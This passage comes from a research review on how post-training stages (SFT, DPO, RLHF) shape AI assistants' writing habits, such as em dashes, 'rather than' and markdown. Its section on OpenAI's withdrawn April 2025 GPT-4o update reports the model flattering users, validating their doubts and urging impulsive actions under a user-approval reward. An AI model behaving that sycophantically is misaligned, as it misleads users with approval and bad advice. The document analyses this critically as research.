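| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The average change is +373%, and none of the four differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra infers that assistant training doesn't make the divergence worse. But a p-value of 0.26 means only that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if training had no effect, not that "no effect" is likely. Showing that training had no effect would require estimates precise enough to rule out any change worth caring about, and with an average that rises almost thirteenfold, the study's estimates are far less precise than that.

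An average of these ratios can hardly be precise. The OLMo assistant used headers about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, and headers alone account for more than four-fifths of its score of 104.60. The ratio is so large because headers almost never occur in Dolma, the collection used for OLMo. They are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the collection used for the other models. Compared with the Pile, the same assistant would use headers about 2.6 times as often as the human text.

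When one feature dominates like this, even a huge effect can fail a significance test. Suppose one of the 24 features changes and the other 23 stay the same. A paired t-test then gives a t of 1 and a p-value of about 0.33, whether the feature has become ten times or ten thousand times as common. Pooling the four pairs wouldn't have made the result significant either. Even if all four had risen, a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, would have given p = 0.125.

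The score fell from base model to assistant in only one pair, Llama 3.1 8B. More than half of that base model's score comes from "delve into", which it used 178 times as often as it appears in the Pile. This is evidence against the view that the phrase comes only from preference training, though a base model released in 2024 may have learned it from assistants' text on the web. The Mistral models aren't a true pair, because the base model is version 0.3 and the assistant is version 0.2.

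Mahapatra proposes instead that the style comes from how people use these models. Users mostly ask for explanations and essays, which contain more headers and lists than text in general, and a model that has started a list tends to continue it. Both effects are plausible and may well explain why even base models scored far above 1. But they can't explain a difference between a base model and its assistant, since both answered the same 15 essay prompts. The paper is also inconsistent about where in training the style arises, placing it "later in the pipeline" in one passage and "upstream of alignment" in another.

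### Em dashes as leftover markdown

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, attributes models' use of em dashes to both pretraining and later training. Much of the text models learn from comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where writers use markdown, a way of marking headings, lists and bold type with ordinary characters. Dashes in markdown often mark a boundary between parts. Freeburg argues that models learn to divide text into parts and still do so with em dashes when they have to write plain prose, because the em dash is also normal punctuation. Later training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

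Freeburg asked twelve assistants for essays, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold text, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 10.6 to 9.1 per thousand words, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. Two Llama models used no em dashes with or without the instruction. Eight essays by human writers averaged 3.2 per thousand words and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so several of the assistants were well within the human range.

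The differences between companies suggest that developers' choices matter a lot, since the companies presumably all trained on plenty of markdown. OpenAI's models differ from each other almost as much, with GPT-5.4 down to 1.4 per thousand words. Freeburg attributes the level to RLHF, but uses the term for all the later training and acknowledges that SFT data and other choices contribute.

The only direct comparison of a base model with its assistant version is very small. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and the assistant version produced none in 9,241. If both used em dashes at the same rate, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about 5% of the time. Markdown features also fell, from 28 to 5. For this model, training as an assistant seems to have reduced the habits that people blame on that training. Freeburg concedes that the theory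 is hard to refute, because it can explain frequent em dashes as a habit that later training amplified and their absence as the same training suppressing it.

### Following one model through its checkpoints

A better comparison uses checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Tülu 3 and the Olmo models have public checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage. The SFT and DPO checkpoints have the same size, pretraining and chat format, so a difference in style between them comes from the DPO stage.

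Anand and colleagues used these checkpoints, but with an indirect measure. They averaged the internal activations of a base model and of its assistant, where activations are the numbers a network computes to predict the next word. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space. They removed this direction from the assistant's activations as it wrote, then measured how much less often detectors flagged the text. For seven of eleven assistants, Pangram's flagging rate fell by more than 70 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

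The next table shows by how many points the removal lowered Pangram's rate at each stage. A negative number means the detector flagged more texts after the removal.

| Kind of text | Tülu 3 8B: SFT | DPO | Final | Olmo 3 7B: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fiction | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
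| Opinion | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces the most stable signature and later stages add effects that depend on the kind of text, mainly in news and scientific abstracts. Tülu 3 fits this description well, but Olmo 3 doesn't, because its average across the five kinds of text is −5 points at SFT and about +5 after DPO.

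The table measures how much of the style disappears when one direction is removed, not how strong the style is at each stage. After DPO, removing the direction barely changes Tülu 3's essays, but Pangram still flagged 99% of the final model's texts. DPO may have spread the style over many directions, so that removing one has little effect. The table is compatible with SFT producing most of the style, but it can't establish that.

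Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured style at each stage more directly. They had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue thousands of published short stories, most of them from *The New Yorker*. A separate network turned each continuation into numbers designed to capture its style and ignore its content. The researchers used these numbers to calculate how far a model's continuations, as a group, were from the human ones. They also measured how much style varied from story to story.

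| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human style | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation between stories (human = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. Such a wide spread overlaps with almost any style, so the model's low distance doesn't mean that it wrote like a *New Yorker* author. SFT narrowed the spread to slightly less than the human level, and DPO then cut it nearly in half.

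The base model received only the story, while the other three models received a chat instruction, so Li and colleagues say that the step from the base model to SFT combines the effects of format and training. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, and that step moved the style another 0.12 away from the human texts, compared with 0.16 for the step before. When the model continued the same story five times, the variation between the versions fell mostly at DPO, from 83% of the base model's level after SFT to around 40%. These results are good evidence that preference training changed the style of this model's fiction beyond what SFT had done.

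A change in style during the DPO stage is weaker evidence that the *choices* between answers caused it. The stage also exposes the model to new text, and many of the chosen answers in Olmo 3's comparisons came from a larger Qwen model. Imitating those answers might have moved the style in the same direction. Researchers could check by training one copy of the SFT model on the full comparisons and another copy to imitate only the chosen answers.

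### Why different studies blame different stages

Several other projects have compared checkpoints, mostly measuring how varied or predictable a model's answers are. Variety is only an indirect measure of style, since a model could give sixteen different opinions in the same tone, but a model with strong habits will tend to be less varied in some respects.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the two versions of Olmo 3 7B, Instruct and Think (which reasons at length before answering). They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor in stories by OLMo 2, which is roughly the number of next tokens that a model treats as plausible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measures how unlikely a model's stories are according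 to a base model from another family.

| Measure | Model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning (% of base level) | Olmo 3 7B Think | −62 | −4 | Karouzos and colleagues |
| | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | −38 | −23 | |
| Branching factor (%) | OLMo 2 7B | −42.3 | −20.5 | *Beyond Surface Alignment* |
| | OLMo 2 13B | −14.9 | −25.6 | |
| Surprise to an outside model (% of base level) | OLMo 2 | −9.2 | +2.2 | *Is the Judge Its Twin?* |
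| | Zephyr | −24.9 | +0.9 | |

SFT has the larger effect in five of the six rows, but for OLMo 2, which stage has the larger effect depends on model size. The result also depends on the measure. In the last two rows, almost all of the increase in predictability came at SFT, but when each family's own trained model scored the same stories, they continued to become more predictable at DPO. So SFT made the writing more conventional, and DPO moved it further towards a style specific to the model family.

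The data matter too. Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of stages but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data, since Think's came from only two models and Instruct's from a wider range of sources. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and recovered some of the variety already lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds more generally that SFT can make a model's outputs either more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

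The order of the stages also affects how much each one appears to change the style. Suppose DPO multiplies the odds of a stock phrase by five. If the phrase appears in 10% of answers after SFT, DPO raises that to 36%, a gain of 26 points. If it already appears in 90%, DPO adds only 8 points. Think may have lost so little variety at DPO because it had little left to lose. A small change at DPO therefore doesn't show that the preference in the comparisons was weak.

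### How a preference can arrive through SFT

A habit that a model learns in SFT may still come from another model's preference training, because many developers no longer rely on people to write the example answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data drew on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained as assistants. If RLHF gave those models a habit, Olmo 3 could learn it by imitating their answers before its own preference training began.

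A model's answers also tend to be more uniform than answers by many different people. *SCAR* (2024), which presents a method for selecting SFT data, notes that GPT-3.5's answers often share a structure, with bullet points and similar transitional phrases, while people's answers vary more. Training a model to imitate GPT-3.5 therefore exposes it to the same few habits repeatedly.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a checkpoint comparison. An older assistant used a stock phrase in 1% of its answers before preference training and in 20% afterwards. A developer uses its later answers as SFT data for a new model, which then uses the phrase in 20% of its answers. DPO raises that to 22%. A researcher comparing the new model's checkpoints would attribute 19 points to SFT and 2 to preference training. But without the older assistant's preference training, only 1% of the SFT answers would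 have contained the phrase, so the new model would have had few examples of it to learn from.

The researcher's figures would be correct, and the new model's developer could use them to decide which stage to change, but they wouldn't show where the habit began. Finding that out would require training some copies of the new model on SFT answers the older assistant wrote before its preference training and others on answers it wrote afterward, then checking which copies picked up the phrase. OpenAI's models provide a similar case, in which a reward encouraged mentions of goblins in one model and those mentions later appeared in the SFT data for another.

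The indirect route is a possibility to check, but it doesn't justify blaming every habit on preferences. GPT-3.5 also learned from examples that people wrote, and its bullet points may have come from those. Olmo 3 Think's SFT answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which learned largely from checkable answers, so preferences are a less obvious source of its habits.

### What this means for the claim about cause

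SFT and DPO both changed the writing style of the models whose checkpoints researchers have examined, and SFT often changed it more. The common claim that preference training alone produced the change is therefore wrong for these models, if taken literally.

The more modest claim, that preference training contributes something of its own, has much better support. The evidence is strongest for length and for lists and bold text. Singhal and colleagues started RLHF from an SFT model and found that its answers got longer, and Zhang and colleagues changed the preference comparisons and found that the formatting changed with them. Li and colleagues' checkpoints also support the claim for the style of fiction, at least for one Olmo model. The evidence is thinner for individual words and punctuation, because Juzek and Ward's word counts come from a base model and a finished assistant, and Freeburg's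 em dash data come mostly from finished assistants alone.

Nobody yet knows how much of the familiar style would exist if no developer had ever used preference training. The closest test uses Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, mostly on checkable answers, with no SFT or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that these models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to narrow a model much. But because the models skipped both SFT and DPO, the result can't show which of the two mattered. The models were also no better than the base model at creative writing, winning about half of their comparisons with it.

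## The habit of writing "X rather than Y"

Most research on style covers only one or two parts of the claim about preference training, but Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) examined nearly all of them for the phrase "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, they counted the phrase in papers from their own field, natural language processing (NLP), recorded which uses annoyed readers, and looked for the habit's origin in preference data. They did not measure helpfulness.

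The phrase can describe a real choice, as when a paper says that its authors "use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations". For comparison, the researchers invented a bad example, a promise of "accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones", which is uninformative because nobody would choose the alternative.

### A sevenfold rise

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words. The pattern "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201. Its true increase was probably about tenfold, because only 38% of a sample of the 2019 matches were genuine, compared with 94% in 2026.

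These counts can't show who wrote the sentences. The researchers therefore gave several models the titles and abstracts of real papers and had them write the rest. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts. The Claude figures come from a smaller set of about 90 papers.

| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
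| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Three Claude models | 0.72–0.89 | 1.03–1.19 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used "X rather than Y" no more often than people did in 2019. It had also been through preference training, so preference training doesn't always produce this habit. Something in how the later models were made must have added it.

The habit also appears outside research papers. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 web articles by people with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as the human writers. Barron's found the related form "not just X, it's Y" in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023 and 208 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). People wrote such sentences long before chatbots, though, and Schwab, one of the companies, said its example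 was entirely human work.

### How often readers mind

Two of the researchers, both experienced reviewers, read 1,000 uses of "rather than" with the sentences on either side. They didn't know which year or paper each use came from, and they marked any that annoyed them, for whatever reason. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019. The other was annoyed by 8.3% of the uses from 2026 and none from 2019.

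The two annotators rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Of 652 uses from 2026, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both. If their reactions had been unrelated, about six would have annoyed both. When the researchers showed the annotators some items again without telling them, Annotator 1 gave the same label 76% of the time and Annotator 2 84%, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

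Even if most uses are harmless, a paper with many of them is likely to contain an annoying one. If each use has a chance $p$ of annoying a reader, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with $k$ uses annoys that reader at least once is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that the reader minds none of the $k$ uses. The median paper from 2026 has six uses. For Annotator 1, $0.885^6$ is 0.48, so the chance of at least one annoying use is 52%. For Annotator 2, it is 41%. With twenty uses, the chances rise to 91% and 82%.

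Zamaraeva and colleagues apply the formula to each paper's count and estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy Annotator 1, and 42% contain one that would annoy Annotator 2. For 2019 the figure is about 1%. The increase is only partly due to more frequent use. If the six uses had been as inoffensive as those from 2019, the chance of annoying Annotator 1 would have been only 9%.

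The estimate for Annotator 2 is probably too high. The uses that annoyed this reader tended to come from the same papers, so fewer papers contain one than if the uses were spread at random. There were 24 pairs of annoying uses in which both came from the same paper, compared with about six expected by chance. Annotator 1's labels showed no clear clustering.

It is also unclear how well these two readers represent others. Both expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and although the sources were hidden, a sentence about a recent model can reveal its date. A third researcher labelled 51 uses and was annoyed by most of them, including 12 of 16 from 2019 and 17 of 26 from 2026, but the main analysis leaves out those labels. The study is therefore good evidence that some specialist readers don't want the habit, but it doesn't show how common their reaction is.

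### What the annoying uses have in common

The annoying uses tended to praise one alternative and disparage the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". GPT-6-sol rated how favourably the author presented each alternative, from −2 to +2, without seeing the annotators' labels. For Annotator 1, the average gap between the two ratings was 2.21 points in annoying uses and 0.86 in acceptable ones. For Annotator 2, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94. About a fifth of the acceptable uses favoured the rejected alternative, for example when authors admitted that a better method existed.

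The researchers suspected that in annoying uses of "X rather than Y", Y is a straw man, a position no competent author would hold. People who hadn't judged which uses were annoying found straw men more often among the annoying ones. But the four people who looked for straw men found between 7 and 42 in the same 151 sentences, so the category is too subjective to explain much.

Disavowals, in which authors decline a stronger claim about their own work (as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism"), were a clearer case. In a set that mixed real papers with papers by GPT models, 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses annoyed Annotator 1. For Annotator 2, the figures were 21% and 5%. Disavowals made up none of the 2019 uses in this set, 11% of those from 2026 and 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's.

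Models added disavowals when they revised their papers after a critical review. Disavowals rose from 11% to 23% of the uses of "rather than" for two Claude models, and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6-sol. Part of this increase may come from the prompt, which told the models to "adapt the claims and limitations honestly" if a reviewer wanted experiments they couldn't run.

A disavowal can tell readers how far to trust a result, so deleting every disavowal would make some papers less accurate. But a disavowal in every other paragraph, like a caution attached to every answer, stops helping readers find the claims that need one.

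### Whether raters reward the phrase

Zamaraeva and colleagues next examined four public collections of comparisons. For each phrase, they estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which an answer's odds of being chosen change when it contains the phrase, after adjusting for length. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Phrase | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 chose) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o chose) | HelpSteer2 (people chose) | HelpSteer3 (people chose) |
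|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| X, not Y | 1.24 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| instead of | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| not only X but Y | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |

People favoured answers with "rather than" more than the GPT judges did. At an odds ratio of 1.24, an answer with the phrase would beat an otherwise similar answer about 55% of the time, and at 1.37, about 58%. If the phrase caused the whole advantage, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of it appearing by the odds ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds would rise by a factor of 8.6 for a ratio of 1.24, but only 2.4 for the Tülu 3 ratio of 1.09.

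These preferences may not explain the habit, for two reasons. First, the answers may have differed in other ways that raters liked, such as careful reasoning. Second, the preferences don't match the changes in published papers. People favoured "instead of" about as strongly as "rather than", yet "instead of" became less common in papers. "Not only X but Y" was the only phrase favoured in all four collections, and its use rose by only about half. Companies' private comparisons may show a different pattern, but the public ones don't explain why "rather than" in particular rose so sharply.

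To test the phrase more directly, the researchers made minimal pairs by deleting the clause beginning with "rather than" from 424 sentences taken from papers. Four Skywork reward models scored both versions. To control for length, they also had Claude Opus 5.5 replace the clause with one of equal length that contained no contrast.

All four reward models scored the original sentence higher than the shortened one. The replacement clause produced 54% to 70% of the same gain, so most of the gain came from having more text there. The original still scored higher than the replacement in about 70% of cases. This may reflect a preference for contrast, or the original clause may have suited its sentence better than one written afterwards to fill the gap. For sentences from 2019, only two of the four models scored the original clearly higher than the replacement.

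The last test of origin concerns honesty, which raters often judge. UltraFeedback generated each answer under a randomly assigned instruction to be helpful, honest, truthful or something similar. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction caused the difference, at least in 2023 models. But following an instruction differs from being trained on preferences for honesty. An instruction to state a confidence level is also a request for caution, and it didn't make any of these phrases more common.

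### No rise in Tülu 3

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the habit is a side effect of comparing answers in pairs. Adding "rather than Y" can make a single answer look careful, and a rater who sees it once has little reason to mind. Raters could reward the phrase even though readers tire of it over a long paper or a whole literature, because a comparison between two short answers can't capture the effect of repetition.

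The most direct test didn't support the idea that preference training causes this habit. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B wrote papers from the same 100 abstracts. "Rather than" appeared 23 times in the SFT checkpoint's first drafts, 21 times in the DPO checkpoint's and 26 times in the final model's, and the later checkpoints' drafts were somewhat longer. Counts this small could hide a modest increase, but a rise as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-6-sol would have been obvious.

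The preference data for Tülu 3 favoured the phrase only slightly, so the theory would predict a roughly small effect. A better test would use a model trained on comparisons that strongly favour the phrase. The idea that preference training caused the habit is still a conjecture.

DPO greatly raised Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score without making "rather than" more common in its papers, so the habit does not always accompany a gain in approval.

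Other explanations have similar problems. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) describes a theory about the related form "It's not X; it's Y". Partway through a description, a model may more easily predict an obvious word to reject, and then a better one, than predict the better word immediately. But Tülu 3 and GPT-4o also predict one token at a time, and they rarely use "rather than". A 2026 essay on Cybernetic Forests attributes "It's not X; it's Y" to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which reinforces whatever language a model used on its way to a correct solution. Tülu 3's final training stage is of this kind, and it didn't make "rather than" noticeably more common.

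### The same kind of habit in Mandarin

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Five commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 in a collection of human writing. The human figure is based on only 38 uses, and the people were answering different questions from the models.

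Twelve open checkpoints from five model families ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten were below 0.5. As with "rather than", heavy use was concentrated in the commercial models. Those models also tend to be newer than the open ones, which had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the difference may not come from the companies' preference data.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether each use was needed. For example, telling a user that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk is useful if the user has just upgraded the processor without success, but unneeded if nobody has mentioned the processor or the assistant has already ruled it out. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8% were unneeded and only 1.3% were wrong or misleading. Of the 33 uses in the human writing, 33.3% were unneeded. A language model supplied the labels. Two human annotators also classified 100 of the models' uses and agreed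 with each other on 77%.

Judges seemed to favor the "X rather than Y" construction about equally whether or not a correction was needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared answers containing the construction with versions that kept only the positive statement. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, its average preference for the construction was 0.632 when the context called for a correction and 0.630 when it did not. Training on such judgments would encourage needed and unneeded corrections about equally.

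In this study, the construction became more common after DPO, by 0.15 uses per 10,000 characters (of any kind) for Tülu 3 and 0.12 for OLMo 2. The commercial models' rates ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 on the same measure, so these increases are far too small to account for the gap.

The preference data don't clearly explain even this small rise. In Tülu 3's roughly 272,000 preference pairs, the construction appeared in 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones. After adjustment for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.67 to 1.33). For OLMo 2, it was 1.04 (interval 0.84 to 1.29).

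### Too much in speeches, too little in forum answers

A model can overuse a construction in one genre and underuse it in another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines epanorthosis, the classical name for correcting one's own statement, often for effect. A typical example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia had three Claude models write in several genres and compared the results with human texts.

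In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. Argumentative essays, journalism and encyclopedia articles showed no significant difference. Neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once, and the human speeches were much older than the models' text.

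The program that counted the figure may also have distorted the comparison. On Italian test passages, 82% of its matches in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, adds that Boggia was one of the two people who labelled those passages and their initial agreement was only fair. If the English version made errors at similar rates, the corrected values for informal answers would be about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, so the models' apparent underuse would nearly vanish. Their overuse in speeches would be much larger than reported.

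Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to RLHF, but infers this from other research and did not compare any base model with its assistant version. In Italian, a one-line instruction to avoid the construction reduced it by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays. Boggia also tried to train the habit out of a small Qwen model. After DPO on 570 pairs in which the plain version was preferred, the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Training the model to imitate the plain versions, with a somewhat larger set, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. Boggia read some of the resulting texts and found them coherent, but did not measure whether their meaning had changed or whether readers found them as useful.

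## When a change of style is a side effect

A habit that a model learns in training is a side effect only if the developers did not intend it and some identifiable group would prefer the model without it. The first condition excludes habits that developers trained deliberately, and the second excludes habits that nobody minds, which aren't worth removing.

### What developers aimed at

Companies publish some of their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI also says that it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. The warmth that users notice in ChatGPT compared with a base model is therefore part of the design rather than a side effect, even if they dislike it.

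Whether a change was intended can depend on how it is described. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to reward humility, but they presumably did not want the evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to be playful, but it did not ask for references to goblins. In both cases the developers sought a broad quality and got a particular form of it that they hadn't chosen. The relevant description is the one in the complaint, so if users complain that ChatGPT calls every idea brilliant, it doesn't help to reply that OpenAI wanted a supportive tone.

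A developer's general aims don't show whether it wanted its model to use numbered lists or em dashes. Its instructions to raters, the design of its reward and its response on learning of the habit are better evidence. OpenAI listed verbosity among ChatGPT's limitations in 2022 and removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, so it probably intended neither. Later disapproval is weaker evidence than an aim written down before training, because a company facing complaints has a reason to deny that it wanted the habit.

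### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days of releasing it. OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One of these changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

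Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 less than a plain one on the main signal but 0.3 more on user feedback. With the main signal alone and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. If the developer adds the feedback signal at equal weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 more overall and the multiplier becomes $e^{1}$, or 2.7. A second signal can therefore make training encourage a habit that the first still penalizes.

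OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

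The release began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night because of what it had seen by then. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update brought both a measured gain, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, and an unwanted change, but this doesn't establish that the two are linked. OpenAI went back to the old model, which removed the update's improvements along with the flattery, and it doesn't report training a version with the other changes but without the thumbs-up reward. The gain and the flattery may not even have been separate. If users in the A/B test liked the model partly because it agreed with them, sycophancy accounted for some of the gain, which was measured before anyone had tired of the flattery or acted on the model's advice. OpenAI said that it had "focused too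 much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer instead of choosing between two, so this was not strictly preference training, but it rewards approval in much the same way. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, thought that using such data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The ratings came from ChatGPT's readers, so collecting judgments from readers instead of hired raters doesn't prevent the problem, at least if readers judge each answer right after reading it.

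### Flattering words and bad advice

OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which covers all of these behaviours. The definition gives the problem a name, but its breadth makes it less useful for deciding whether the problem is one of style.

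Suppose a user has argued with their manager and wants to resign that afternoon. One assistant answers, "You clearly know your own worth, and that's admirable. Wait until you have another offer." Another answers, "Yes. Resign today." The first answer flatters the user but gives sensible advice, while following the second, which contains no flattery, may cost the user a month's pay. Deleting the compliment would change only the style of the first answer, and no change of style would improve the advice in the second.

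Whether a flattering tone is unwanted depends on which readers mind it, since some people like compliments and others find them tiresome. Bad advice, however, harms users even if they are delighted with it. The A/B test of the April update was therefore fair evidence about the tone, at least in the short run, but poor evidence about the advice.

### Who does not want it

Raters usually judge answers to questions that other people asked, so they don't know everything the asker knows. They can't run the code on the asker's machine or tell whether an explanation matches what the asker already understood. The programmer in *The RealHumanEval* who wanted code without explanations knew what the code was for. A rater comparing answers to the same request might reasonably have preferred one with an explanation.

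Raters and users also differ in how much time they have and how many answers they see. A rater working through a queue of comparisons has reason to rely on quick signs of quality, such as a thorough-looking layout. A regular user may read thousands of answers from one model, while a rater may see only a few answers to each prompt, often from different models. The rater is therefore less likely to notice a habit that can become annoying with repetition, such as the use of "rather than".

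Some people read an assistant's writing without ever using the assistant. If 200 job applicants each ask an assistant for a cover letter, each may be pleased with the result and choose it over their own draft, but the employer who reads all 200 finds them alike. The employer didn't rate the letters or take part in a comparison, so the developer learns what they think only if they complain in public.

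Raters also disagree with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. People often split over which of two answers was better. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well on the answers that divided people, even when those answers were of similar quality overall. A majority can prefer a style that a large minority would rather not have. OpenAI made a similar point about its 500 million weekly users, for whom "a single default can't capture every preference".

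If we call a change of style "unwanted", we therefore also need to state who doesn't want it and how many people that is. The habits discussed so far are usually unwanted by some specialists, some regular users or an unknown share of the public.

### Text that is harder to understand

Almost any reader would object to prose that is needlessly hard to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, start from a widespread sense that AI text has recently become harder to read. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading:

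- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item"
- nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it"
- stacks of three or more nouns
- clauses such as "the job you hate", which leave out an optional "that"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically
- word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection, and unlikely sequences of three words.

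Nine recent models from the Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi families each held ten conversations with a simulated user, looked for bugs in five programming projects, and wrote essays for seven school assignments. Five smaller open models did some of the same tasks. Clark and colleagues compared the conversations with film subtitles, the programming replies with posts on StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 well-graded essays by American students.

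All nine models used more inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than people did. Most also stacked more nouns, put more distance between related words, and left out more optional "that"s in conversation. The findings on inanimate subjects and rare word combinations come only from the essays, because the researchers had no human baseline for those features in conversation or programming. Students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the human essays, and the researchers didn't ask the models to write like them. Professional writers, too, might use rarer word combinations than teenagers do.

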